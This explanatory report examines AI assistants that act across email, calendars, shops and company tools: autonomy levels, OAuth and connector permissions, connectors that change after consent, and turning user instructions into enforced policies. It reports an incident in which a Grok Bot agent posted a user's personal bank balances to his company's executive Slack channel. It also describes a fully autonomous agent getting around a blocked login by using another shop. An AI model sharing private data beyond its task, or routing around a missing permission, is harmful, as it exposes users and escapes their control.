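# AI assistants that act across several systems under user guidance: scope, risks and control

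## What a multi-system assistant is and how it differs from an autonomous agent

A multi-system assistant is an AI agent that carries out a user's request by acting in two or more of their accounts or applications, such as email, calendar, files, chat, shops and payment. A chatbot can help someone word a reply to a colleague, but a multi-system assistant can also find the colleague's message, work out an answer and send it. Meta launched one, Muse, on 8 September 2026. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) describes its uses as day-to-day tasks such as schedules and shopping. OpenAI followed three weeks later with a rival product called "dots".

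An autonomous agent is an AI system that its developers design to plan and act with no user involvement beyond monitoring and an off switch. It uses much the same technology as an assistant. The two differ in how much the user can still do once the work has begun, so this section describes the shared technology first.

### One request, followed through

Suppose a user's sister has emailed about her birthday dinner, and the user asks an assistant to add the dinner to their calendar and order the cookbook she mentions so that it arrives before the dinner. The request involves a mailbox, a calendar and a shop.

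The assistant is built around a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a mailbox by itself, but it can write a tool call, which is a single request to outside software, such as to read a file or send a message. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers define and test agents, breaks this output into three parts: whether the model makes a call at all, which tool it names, and which arguments it fills in. Each part can fail separately. For example, a model may pick the right calendar tool but give it the wrong date.

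The tool calls come from connectors. A connector is software that links the assistant to an outside service and offers it a set of tool calls there; a mail connector might offer search, read, draft and send. With connectors for all three services, the errand runs as a loop:

1. The model reads the request along with the list of available tool calls, and chooses a mail search for the sister's name.
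2. The software around the model runs the search and adds the result, three messages, to the text in front of the model.
3. The model reads again and opens the likeliest message. Dinner is on Saturday the 19th at seven, and there is a line about a cookbook.
4. It looks up that evening in the calendar, finds it free, and proposes an event.
5. It searches the shop and gets two editions, a hardback that arrives on Friday the 18th and a paperback that arrives the following Monday. It proposes an order for the hardback.
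6. With nothing left to call, it writes a short reply to the user, and the loop ends.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a multi-step agent in one line of pseudocode: while the program should continue, execute the next step. People decide which functions exist, and the model controls which of them are used, when and how.

Much of the errand involves only reading information. Creating the event and placing the order change something outside the conversation, so the software can pause before each and show an approval prompt, where the user allows or refuses one proposed action. Mistral's assistant, Work, stops before any action that creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes something, according to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*. In ChatGPT, the prompt is a card that describes the app and the proposed action. OpenAI's *Managing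 app permissions in ChatGPT* lists buttons to deny the action, allow it once and, in some cases, allow such actions from then on.

The user approves only the final step, the order. Before the order card appears, the model has already determined which email, Saturday and edition the user meant, and no card showed these choices.

### Whom the assistant acts for, and what starts it

There is no agreed definition of "agent". Lassiter and Bent trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and find that leading companies still define the term differently. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition requires models that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A fixed script that pays a bill every month arguably meets OpenAI's definition, because it completes a task for the user, but fails Anthropic's, because it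 doesn't direct its own process.

The beneficiary matters more for an assistant, which acts for the person whose accounts it uses. Suppose the assistant asks a shop about delivery dates and the shop's own customer-service agent answers. Both are agents and may well run on the same model, but only the assistant works for that person. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines a user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI. By that definition, the assistant is a user of the shop's agent, but an agent does not become a user by asking a follow-up question.

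How the work starts is a less reliable test for telling an assistant from an autonomous agent. In the simplest case, the user types a request. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*, ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's product for long jobs across apps and files, can also repeat an action on a schedule, act when an event occurs, or watch for changes over time. These standing instructions are still user requests, though the user gave them earlier.

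Dots stretch the idea further because they can start a task without being asked. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The closest thing to a request from the user is that approval, which comes near the end.

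Users seem to find all this hard to predict. Lassiter and Bent cite 2026 work by Shome and colleagues, whose participants were unsure what an agent could do and what their own role was. Some misunderstood when they had to take over, and some hesitated to type a prompt because they could not tell how much the agent would do in response, a habit the researchers called "prompt gambling".

### Five roles for the user

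Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's makers design it to operate without user involvement. They sort agents into five levels by the user's remaining role. Their running example is a research report on the economic effects of generative AI, but the right-hand column below uses the birthday errand.

| Level and role | What the user can still do | The birthday errand |
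|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans and drives the work, and calls on the agent for help; the agent runs no suggestion without approval | The user opens the email and visits the shop; the agent offers to fill in the calendar entry |
| 2. Collaborator | Edits the plan, splits the tasks, takes over the agent's part at any moment | The user chooses the book while the agent handles the calendar |
| 3. Consultant | Comments on the plan, answers questions, pauses the agent and asks for changes | The agent asks whether the user prefers a hardback or a paperback, then carries on |
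| 4. Approver | Names in advance the actions that need approval, supplies passwords, says yes or no | The agent picks the hardback and shows the order for confirmation |
| 5. Observer | Reads the activity log; can switch everything off | The agent buys the book, and the user finds out from the log |

A collaborator can take over the work directly, whereas a consultant may have to steer the agent by sending messages. The agent asks a consultant (level 3) what they want, but asks an approver (level 4) to confirm a choice it has already made. Feng and colleagues think level 4 suits tasks with many small, low-stakes decisions, but they worry that a disengaged approver will end up approving requests without scrutiny.

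Level 5 is stricter than the everyday meaning of "autonomous" because the observer cannot give any input. If the shop requires a login that the agent lacks, a level 4 agent asks the user for it, while a level 5 agent keeps trying or finds a way around the problem, perhaps by using another shop.

### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng and colleagues base their argument on holding the model, tools, computer and request fixed across all five levels. If the same system can run at level 1 or level 5, its makers, not its capability, determine the level. A very capable agent stays at a low level when it has to consult the user before each action, while a mediocre one can run unattended on a simple job with clear bounds.

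This seems broadly right, and it matters in practice because it means developers can't justify reducing supervision just because a model is better. But an agent's autonomy still depends partly on its capability. A level 4 agent is meant to ask before consequential actions, so it has to recognise them, which Feng and colleagues concede may be hard to do reliably. Suppose the calendar entry automatically sends the sister an invitation. A model that overlooks this will skip the prompt and, for that one step, behave like a level 5 agent, whatever its makers intended.

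The proposed test has a similar problem, in that its score doesn't distinguish an agent that needs help because its makers built in a confirmation from one that needs help because it got lost. An evaluator would first run the agent alone, then add user involvement round by round, starting with bare approvals, until the agent reaches a set threshold of success. An agent that passes alone counts as level 5. For the others, only a record of what the user did could show why the agent needed help, which is presumably why the procedure includes one.

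### The dispute over ceding control

Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people increase as a user cedes control, and that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. They think semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control, have a better balance of benefit and risk.

This rests on analysis rather than a count of accidents. Mitchell and colleagues gathered statements about agents from product marketing, industry surveys, news and research, sorted them under values such as accuracy, efficiency and safety, and reasoned about how rising autonomy affects each value. They argue that accuracy gets steadily worse. A model that only chooses a tool can choose the wrong one, but in a multi-step agent mistakes carry over into later steps. In the birthday errand, if the agent misreads the date in the email, both the calendar entry and the delivery deadline will be wrong. The effect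 on some other values is mixed. An agent that needs less guidance is more helpful, for example, but the risk rises along with the benefit.

Feng and colleagues disagree less than the titles suggest. They grant that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they defend it where the material is so complex that a user's intervention would add errors, or where the agent works in a closed environment and cannot affect the outside world. They also point out that if a level 4 agent can do something dangerous as soon as a user gives a simple approval, its risks are similar to those of an agent that needs no approval. This is a reason to doubt that level 5 is uniquely dangerous, but it is equally a reason to doubt that a simple approval step makes an agent safe.

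Part of the dispute comes from the use of two different scales. The highest level on Mitchell and colleagues' scale is an agent that writes and runs its own code beyond predefined constraints. The highest level on Feng and colleagues' scale is an agent that the user cannot steer. An assistant that writes programs on its own cloud computer but asks before it spends money could sit near the top of the first scale and a level lower on the second. People can therefore agree on what such a product does and still disagree about whether it is "fully autonomous".

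Risk plausibly grows as the user gives up control if the tools stay the same, but not necessarily if the tools differ. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs all day without supervision but can call only a calculator. It is highly autonomous, yet it could do very little damage.

### Assistants that work while the user is away

The products on sale in December 2026 are hard to place on either scale. OpenAI calls dots "always-on agents" in *Introducing dots* but calls a dot a "proactive assistant" in *Getting started with your dot*. Meta calls Muse a personal agent. According to Meta's announcement, which Ortutay quotes, Muse helps a person plan towards a goal and then "advances the work on its own", and it can fill out forms and negotiate.

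Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots both give the user some control. *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) reports that Muse draws up its own plan and carries it out once the user has authorised it, while a separate agent, Sentinel, checks that Muse does nothing the user has not approved. According to *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* (Fried, 2026), the user sets a dot's goal and boundaries, and the dot contacts the user when it needs attention or more detail.

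*OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes one of OpenAI's demonstrations, which is similar to the birthday errand. A dot notices that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two food deliveries with prices. The user picks one. The dot then shows the order details and waits for approval before placing the order. Within this one task, the user is a consultant on Feng and colleagues' scale when choosing the meal and an approver when confirming the order.

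Different rules apply when the user is absent. Keverenge reports that a dot's unprompted background research uses read-only tools. *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) likewise describes read-only reviews of connected apps between conversations. This limit applies to research that a dot starts on its own initiative. Work towards a goal the user has set can go further, subject to Custom Rules, which let the user block particular actions or require approval for them. The user can also watch the work, redirect it or pause it, so a dot is not strictly a level 5 agent. However, a user who is asleep does none of this and is in effect an observer during those hours.

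Grok Bot, xAI's assistant, has an explicit rule for approval prompts when the user is absent. When its automated review of actions is on, a prompt from a chat the user is taking part in waits for an answer. A prompt from work that started without the user, such as a routine or a message from another Bot, expires after about ten minutes and the action does not run, according to xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*. The expired card may still offer a button to allow the action automatically in future, so a user who returns to a missed prompt can grant standing permission with one press.

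That button points to the most practical reason the line between assistant and autonomous agent has blurred, which is that users can choose how much the system does without asking. ChatGPT has up to four permission settings for connected apps. "Always ask" prompts the user before the model reads app information. "Allow read actions" lets the model read without asking but prompts the user before changes. "Allow low-risk actions" also lets it make lower-risk changes without asking, and "Allow all actions" removes the additional prompts for any action the app supports.

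Under the first setting, the assistant could interrupt the user half a dozen times during the birthday errand. Under the last, it could go from the mailbox to the checkout without pausing, unless another safeguard interrupts it. The model, connectors and request are the same under every setting. This is the situation Feng and colleagues had in mind, except that here the user makes part of the design decision.

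OpenAI warns that "Allow all actions" carries elevated risk and keeps it out of the standard account-wide menu, though it may be available for an individual app or connected account. Permissions can also differ between accounts, so a user could let ChatGPT act freely in the calendar but require it to ask before every step in the shop. A level of autonomy therefore describes a connection at a given moment, rather than a product or a task, and calling ChatGPT "a level 4 agent" leaves out how its autonomy varies between connections and over time.

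Multi-system assistants are gaining reach. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI extended dots to its cheaper Plus subscription. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that dots can now sign in to websites with ChatGPT's Password Manager, and that Plus subscribers in the United States get Wallet, a feature for completing purchases inside ChatGPT with the user's approval.

### Breadth is a separate matter from autonomy

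Breadth is the number of systems in which an assistant can act, and autonomy is how little the user takes part. Adding sign-ins and shops increases breadth but does not by itself reduce the user's involvement. Feng and colleagues draw a similar distinction between autonomy and what they call agency, which grows with the tools an agent can use. The calculator agent has little agency and much autonomy, while an agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback is the reverse. Mitchell and colleagues list a property similar to breadth under "versatility", which includes how many domains an agent can work in (such as email, calendars and news) and how well it exchanges information with other programs.

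Breadth can make the user's review harder even when autonomy stays low. This argument rests on how approval works, since neither group measured it. If an assistant can reach only the calendar, the user can look there before approving a new event and see nearly everything that bears on the decision, including the effect. If the assistant can also reach the mailbox and the shop, the evidence for an action in one system lies in another. The order card can show a title, a price and an address, but the reason for the order is in an email and the deadline is in the calendar.

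The number of such links grows faster than the number of systems. If information can pass from any system to any other, *n* systems have *n*(*n* − 1) one-way links, so three systems have six and ten have ninety. No real task uses them all, and a careful user will connect only a few of the more than 4,000 apps that Keverenge says a dot can work with. Still, with each link, the assistant can put correct information in the wrong message or use incorrect information to make a purchase.

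Mistakes are also harder to undo in some systems than in others. A user can easily delete a calendar entry, but cannot unsend an email, and may have to post a book back to return it. Someone who reviews a series of approval prompts therefore has to apply different standards from one to the next. Feng and colleagues touch on the same effect in their proposal for certificates, which an outside body would issue to state the highest level at which an agent may operate. A developer would have to renew the certificate when the agent gains a new tool, because a tool that can alter a database, for instance, adds situations in which the agent may need approval.

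More approval prompts help only partly. With "Always ask" on, the assistant has about as little autonomy in the birthday errand as ChatGPT allows, and the user sees a card for each step. But suppose the sister moved the dinner to Thursday in another message, which the model did not open. The card for the hardback, which arrives on Friday, would look the same. To catch the error, the user would have to read the messages, which is the work the assistant was supposed to save.

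## How an assistant gets access to a user's accounts

Users commonly give an assistant access to their accounts in four ways: through a consent screen, a connector, a browser that is already signed in, or the files on their own computer. One product may well use all four. They differ in what the user sees when granting access and in what the user has to do later to revoke it.

### The consent screen

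OAuth is a standard that lets one company's software use an account at another company without learning the password. To connect a mail account, for example, the user presses "connect" in the assistant, and the mail provider's own sign-in page opens. After signing in, the user sees a consent screen that names the assistant and lists the permissions it requests, called scopes. Reading mail might be one scope and sending it another. If the user agrees, the provider issues a token, a long string of characters that the assistant sends with each later request. The provider looks up which account and scopes the token stands for, then carries out the request or refuses it.

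The user normally sees this screen once. The token often expires within hours, but many providers also issue a refresh token, which software can exchange for a new one without asking the user again. A grant can therefore remain valid for months or years after the task ends. Some services set a limit. The payments company Stripe, for example, ends every connection a fixed time after sign-in, according to *Use the computer and apps*, an xAI guide to Grok Bot.

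A token does not give the assistant more access than the user has. If a colleague has shared a spreadsheet with the user as view-only, the assistant can't edit it either. Anthropic describes the same rule for companies that use its assistant Claude, where an administrator first allows a connector for a group and each member then signs in with their own account.

### The connector

A connector uses the token whenever it passes one of the model's tool calls to the service. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for how such software describes its tools to a model. These connectors are called MCP servers, and each one supplies a list of its tools that gives every tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it takes.

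The token's scopes limit what the connector can do at the service, and the connector's tool list further limits what the model can do through it. For example, a mail connector may have no send tool even though its token allows sending.

In Grok Bot, the user picks an app from a catalogue and signs in, or asks a Bot to add it. A Bot can also add an MCP server from outside the catalogue. The access tokens stay on servers run by Cursor, whose account system Grok Bot uses, and the Bot calls the tools without receiving the tokens. The connection belongs to the user's whole account, so every Bot the user runs can use it.

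### The signed-in browser

Where a service has no connector, the assistant can use its website as a person would. Grok Bot has a cloud computer with its own browser, which keeps working when the user closes their laptop. The user either signs in there directly or lets the Bot fill in a saved login. xAI has built this so that the password never reaches the model. This does not protect the account itself, because once the page is open the Bot can press any button the user could.

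This route has no list of scopes. The user sees an ordinary login, and the assistant looks like an ordinary customer to the website, although some sites can now tell the difference. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that banks have detected personal AI agents inside customers' accounts. The session lasts until the site ends it or somebody signs out, and Grok Bot keeps sessions between tasks.

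A browser can also bypass limits on the other routes. If a company blocks the connector for a service, its staff's Bots can still open that service's website unless the company separately restricts network access. Permission to read email also helps the assistant sign in to other accounts, which a user would not guess from a consent screen about email. When a site emails a one-time code to verify a sign-in, Grok Bot can read the code from a connected Gmail or Outlook account.

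### Files on the user's own computer

Grok Bot requires separate permission to use the user's own computer. The first time a Bot tries to run a command there, the user sees a card and can allow or refuse access for Grok Bot "and all Bots", either once or permanently. xAI sets the default to asking every time. A command can usually read or change most of the files that the user can, so "Always allow" can also give Bots access to files the user didn't have in mind, such as tax returns.

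Other assistants run on the user's machine. One of them, OpenClaw, keeps its credentials in a configuration file. Krebs on Security (2026) reports a warning from Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, that some users had left OpenClaw's administration page open to the internet, which let outsiders read the whole file, including every credential the agent used. Keeping tokens on a company's servers avoids this problem, but the user then has to trust the company with them.

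### The gap between access and task scope

Suppose the user asks the assistant only to put the dinner in the calendar. The task scope is what that request covers, which is reading one email and creating one event. The access is everything the assistant can technically read or change. Grok Bot's Gmail app can search and read the connected mailbox, draft and send messages, and apply labels. Even if the mailbox holds 40,000 messages, the assistant needs to read only one of them, and it doesn't need to send any.

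Least privilege is the rule that a program should have only the permissions its current job requires. It limits the damage when the model misreads a request or follows an instruction that a stranger has hidden in an email (prompt injection, which a later section covers). An assistant that only has permission to read email, for example, cannot send a message in either case.

The rule is hard to follow because services define scopes by type of data and type of action, while the user's request concerns a particular person and day. To use SharePoint, a system for sharing company files, Grok Bot needs a Microsoft permission called Sites.Read.All. This permission covers all sites, but each employee's assistant can reach only the sites that employee can open. Google Drive has long offered a narrower scope that covers only the files a user opens or picks with a particular app. That works well when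 the user knows which file the job needs.

Often the user doesn't know which email the assistant needs. Better scopes would not fix this, because nobody can limit a permission to the right email until someone has found it, and finding it is part of what the user wanted the assistant to do. With Grok Bot, a user can claim a separate email address for their Bots, forward the sister's message to it and leave Gmail unconnected. The assistant then gets one message instead of 40,000, but the user has to find that message first.

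Permission to make changes is easier to limit than permission to read, since the user can often tell in advance what a task should change, such as adding only one calendar event. In Claude, blocking a connector's write and delete tools makes it read-only. Even so, a standing permission has to cover whatever the user may ask for later, so it will nearly always be broader than any one task requires.

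In companies, the user's own account often has access to too much as well. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports a Syskit survey of 327 people responsible for Microsoft 365 at organisations in the United States and Britain. Only 43% had completed a thorough review of permissions before deploying AI tools on Microsoft 365 data, and 41% of organisations had SharePoint sites open to all staff. Yet 91% of respondents were confident they could see which agents were active and what those agents could reach. Syskit sells software for managing such permissions and so has an interest in alarming numbers, though its chief executive's explanation is plausible. A file shared with the whole company years ago did little harm while nobody found it, but an AI tool can bring it up in answer to a question.

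### Bank balances in a company channel

In October 2026 the technology founder and investor Shane Mac wrote on X that an AI agent had posted his personal bank balances under his name in his company's Slack, a workplace chat service. *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Mac's Grok Bot sent the post, a "monthly financial audit", to the executive team's channel. The post itemised a home gym that Mac was building in a barn, including the septic tank drains. When Mac complained, the Bot replied that it was "checking Exec Team now and deleting it if it's still up".

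None of the published accounts mentions an attacker. Ancell reports in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (2026) that the leak came after agents shared one cloud computer. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026), a second-hand account in Ukrainian, attributes it to a mix-up of chat names. This explanation is thinly sourced but compatible with Ancell's, since the Bot may have had access to the channel through the shared computer and chosen it because of the confused name.

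According to Grok Bot's documentation, all of a user's Bots work on the same cloud computer, where they can open one another's files and browser sessions. Each Bot can also use every connected app. The Slack app posts as the user, in any channel where the user can post. If a file on that computer contains bank figures and someone has connected Slack for any purpose, every Bot can read the figures and post them to those channels.

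Each of these grants is reasonable on its own. A Bot that audits spending has to read the accounts, and a Bot that helps at work has to post in Slack. No consent screen covered sending bank details to the executive team, because each screen dealt with one service. Links between systems grow as the previous section described, but here a link made for one agent is also open to the others.

xAI now tells users plainly not to rely on separate Bots as a security boundary, on a page last updated on 23 November, weeks after the incident. For real separation, Cursor's *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise* advises giving the work its own Cursor user, with its own computer and credentials. Ancell's article includes the line that Mac "should've read the fine print". That seems harsh, because someone who sets up one Bot for household money and another for work could easily assume that they have separate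 credentials.

Other designs add a safeguard before private data enters a shared space. When somebody's request in a work channel needs their personal connectors, Claude asks that person before using them. Anthropic also lets the person review results before they appear in the channel, either all of them or only those that a sensitive-content check flags. Mac would have seen the audit before colleagues did under the first option, but under the second only if the check had flagged it, though such a check is presumably meant to catch bank balances.

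### Connectors that change after consent

A user who reads a consent screen carefully learns what a connector can do that day, but the connector can change later. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* followed 2,517 connectors in the Claude and ChatGPT directories from mid-May to the end of June 2026 and found that 931, or 37%, changed in some way. PromptArmor is a security company that sells a service for monitoring such changes.

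News reports turned this into a finding about permissions. The headline of Antipov (2026), in *Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту?*, tells Russian readers that permissions changed in a third of connectors. The 37% is broader than that, since it also includes connectors whose developers only reworded a tool's description. These are the main changes that PromptArmor counted:

| Change | Number |
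|---|---|
| New tools in connectors that were already live | 1,686 |
| Tool descriptions rewritten | 1,127 |
| Tools that changed which inputs they accept | 664 |
| Connectors that began adding their own instructions to the model's context | 283 |
| New OAuth scopes requested | 86 |
| Read-only connectors that gained tools to create, edit or delete | 21 |
| Individual tools reclassified from read-only to able to write | 12 |

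Fewer than one connector in a hundred went from read-only to write access. Far more connectors gained tools, and some well-known ones gained many. Dropbox's connector went from 8 tools to 24, and the number marked as destructive rose from zero to four. Slack's went from 14 tools to 32 and from one scope to 34, and it can now create channels, invite people and delete messages.

The nine minutes in the title is an average over the whole collection. That is roughly 6,700 changes in six weeks, or fewer than three per connector, and the connector for Datadog, a monitoring service, accounts for 310 of them. The 37% may be too low, because many of the 2,517 connectors had probably joined partway through and had less time to change. The two directories together listed about 1,440 connectors in early May and 2,470 at the end of June.

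PromptArmor found that these changes rarely came with a notice or a new request for consent. For new tools, this is largely because of how OAuth works. If the user has already granted a scope that allows deleting files, the developer can add a delete tool later without sending the user back to the consent screen. New scopes normally require the user to agree again, because an existing token doesn't cover them. The 1,686 new tools in the table are therefore more likely than the 86 new scopes to take effect without the user noticing, even though the new scopes look like the most serious item.

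Changing a tool's description can also matter, even when its permissions stay the same, because the model uses the description to decide when to call the tool. The connector for a service called Aleph now instructs the model to call a feedback tool whenever a result is wrong or incomplete. PromptArmor points out that this feedback could contain sensitive data the user was working with. The study shows what connectors became able to do, but it records no cases of harm from the changes.

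### Taking access back

Each route has its own off switch, and using one leaves the others as they were.

| Route | How the user withdraws it | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth grant | Revoke the assistant's authorisation in the service's own settings | Anything the assistant has already read |
| Connector | Uninstall it in the assistant, and revoke the authorisation at the service too | A browser session at the same service |
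| Signed-in browser | Sign out of the site in the assistant's browser | A saved login that can open a new session; downloaded files |
| Local computer | Change the setting to "Never allow" | Copies on the assistant's cloud computer |

Deleting an assistant may not end the access it was given. Deleting one of xAI's Bots, for example, leaves its files and browser sessions on the shared computer, where the user's other Bots can still open them. xAI's recommended steps include stopping scheduled routines, signing out of websites, revoking connectors at the source service and removing sensitive files.

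Anthropic suggests that companies create a dedicated account for Claude in each service instead of connecting an employee's login. An administrator can then revoke the assistant's access separately, and each service's logs show which actions were the assistant's. A dedicated account works well for a bug tracker or a shared drive, but it helps little with the birthday errand, because the sister wrote to the user's own address.

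Revoking an assistant's access stops future reading but does not undo what it has already read. The text may remain in a chat history, a file or a message the assistant has sent. Mac's Bot could delete the post from Slack, but a colleague who had already opened it could still remember what it said.

The data may also have gone to companies the user has never heard of. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* reports that 189 of the 487 connectors in Claude's directory appear to pass requests to a second AI service. Antipov gives the example of a search for a Zoom meeting, which can be sent to outside models that Zoom uses. Revoking the Zoom connection prevents new searches, but any copies of data from earlier searches are still subject to those companies' retention rules.

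### Narrower grants from Microsoft and Apple

Microsoft is trying to replace standing grants of access with temporary ones. *Microsoft Targets Rogue AI Agents With Dynamic Permissions, Risk Scoring* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company wants businesses to treat AI agents as insiders, and is adding controls that grant access for each task and restrict it as an agent's risk score rises. An assistant given mail access for the birthday errand would then lose it when the errand was over, which is an improvement on a grant that lasts for years.

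With per-task grants, a person or program still has to work out from the request what access the task needs. If the mail service only offers access to the whole mailbox, a per-task grant still covers the whole mailbox, but for a shorter time. Per-task grants also do little to stop an assistant from sending data to the wrong place. If Mac had asked for the audit as a private Slack message, the task would have needed the bank data and permission to post in Slack. A grant limited to those two things could still have allowed the assistant to post the audit in the executive channel. Preventing that would require a permission that specifies the recipient.

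Full Disk Access is a macOS setting that lets an app read data the system otherwise keeps from it, including messages and browsing history. Pandey (2026), in *Apple wants to stop you from blindly trusting AI agents*, reports that Apple intends to put stricter controls on the setting because AI agents are gaining access to such data. This should make users less likely to grant access carelessly. But the permission applies to the whole app, so a user who grants it for one task also grants it for later ones. The setting also protects only data on the Mac, so an assistant that runs in the cloud can read the same correspondence through a Gmail connector without Full Disk Access.

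## How a user's instructions become limits on action

When an assistant has access to a mailbox, a shared drive and a company's accounts, the user's request has to limit what it does there. The model can apply that limit itself, because training gives it a sense of what belongs to a task and what to leave alone. The software around the model can also enforce the limit by refusing a tool call, whatever the model has concluded. Training produces only a tendency, which can sometimes fail. Software can be more reliable, but it stops only the kinds of action that somebody has specified.

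Limits on an assistant's actions start from the user's words, and people tend to write to an assistant as they would to a colleague. For example, the owner of a small company might ask an assistant to get the year's accounts ready and add, "only send totals to the auditor".

### What the sentence leaves open

A bookkeeper would probably know what the owner meant. On paper the sentence has at least two meanings:

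- If a message goes to the auditor, it contains nothing but totals.
- If a message contains totals, it goes to nobody but the auditor.

If a program enforced only the rule about what the auditor receives, the assistant could email the full ledger to a stranger, and if it enforced only the rule about who receives totals, the assistant could send the full ledger to the auditor. The owner most likely wanted both rules, plus an unstated one that the ledger stays inside the company.

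"Totals" isn't much clearer. If a department has one employee, its payroll total is that person's salary. A spreadsheet can show totals on the front sheet and keep the individual entries on a hidden one. It is also unclear whether the owner has told the assistant to send the totals, or has only limited what it may send when later told to.

A longer instruction would settle some questions about what the assistant may do, but the owner can't foresee them all, so the model and the software have to determine the rest.

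### What developers train the model to do

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, and the current version dates from 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company updated the document because models now take more consequential actions, so they need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

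The Spec's chain of command determines whose instructions count. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) also describes a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on how the model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people intend. For example, if the owner once told the assistant that salaries were confidential, that would presumably be a reason to leave out the payroll total of the one-person department.

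When a request is unclear, OpenAI expects a model acting as an agent to "fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects" (*Our approach to the Model Spec*, March 2026). For example, an assistant sending one file might create a sharing link that has the side effect of letting anyone open the whole folder.

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) listed several ways to reduce the damage from a model's own errors, including controlling side effects, staying within bounds, expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. That advice probably still holds, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared that version with the updated one and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. But Mowshowitz complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, and so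 don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, Anthropic, January 2026) gives more concrete examples of task scope. It says Claude should interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content rewritten. The example closest to the case of the owner's accounts is about programming. While fixing one bug, Claude should point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them. An assistant that followed this advice and found an expense entered twice would tell the owner and leave the entry alone.

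Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude to ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity". They also say that needless questions during simple agentic tasks make Claude annoying and less useful. Whether the owner's sentence is genuinely ambiguous depends on what requests come in. If only the auditor wants figures, the two readings differ little, and the assistant doesn't need to ask which one the owner meant. If the company's bank later asks for the same totals, one reading allows a reply and the other forbids it, so the assistant should ask the owner.

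A firmer limit applies to serious cases. Askell and Carlsmith do not want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even when the user asks for them. This limit would cover wiping the company's only copy of its records, but it does not obviously cover emailing someone's salary to the wrong person.

These documents influence what a model does but don't guarantee it. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* describes using the text at various stages of training, but Askell and Carlsmith concede that Claude's behaviour may not always reflect it. They generally prefer judgement to strict rules because rules often fail to anticipate a situation, though rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify and are harder to manipulate. They think rules make most sense where errors are serious enough that predictability becomes critical. They are writing about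 rules for the model, but this is also a good argument for putting some of a user's limits into software.

### Specification, derivation and enforcement

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examine how software can impose limits on an agent's actions. They call a set of limits a policy and focus on policies that differ between users. A developer could instead set the same rule for every user, such as letting an agent send passport details only to the websites of recognised airlines. This would hinder a customer who books through a specialist travel service, and it would be too lax for someone who never wants to share the details.

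Michael and Roesner divide policy handling into three stages. Specification is the form the policy takes, both on the user's screen and inside the system. Derivation is how the system turns what the user entered into the version it will apply. Enforcement is how the system detects violations while the agent is working.

The owner's instruction fares differently in each form of specification:

| Form | What the owner enters | What becomes of the instruction |
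|---|---|---|
| Natural language | "Only send totals to the auditor" | It keeps the owner's wording and all the ambiguity, so a person or a model has to interpret it |
| Multiple choice | For the mail tool: always allow, ask each time, or block | No option mentions totals or the auditor; with "ask each time", the owner has to apply the rule personally to every message |
| Structured rule | Allow a message if the only recipient is the auditor's address, the text follows a fixed template and every attachment has the label "total"; block every other message that contains accounts data | Ordinary code can check it, but the owner must first settle the open questions, and something has to attach the labels correctly |

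Most people will recognise the multiple-choice version from their phones, but here it leaves out nearly everything the owner said. "Always allow" would let the ledger go to anyone, and "block" would leave the auditor without the totals.

The structured rule depends heavily on its labels. Some of the systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed are built around similar labels, which allow public data to go to a private tool but prevent private data from going to a public one. They found that users of such systems can often label their own request but not the outside data or the tools. In such a system, the owner could mark the instruction as confidential but not the ledger, which is what needs protection.

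How the system derives the stored policy matters whenever that policy differs from what the user entered. If the owner writes a structured rule, the system can use it as it stands. If the owner chooses from a menu, fixed code can translate the choice. If the owner types a sentence, an AI model can turn it into a structured rule, but the model has to pick a meaning for "only". Some systems ask for no rule and have a model predict one from the request and its context. Given just "get the accounts ready for the auditor", such a system might infer that the auditor should receive the ledger, which is a reasonable guess about auditors but the opposite of what this owner wants.

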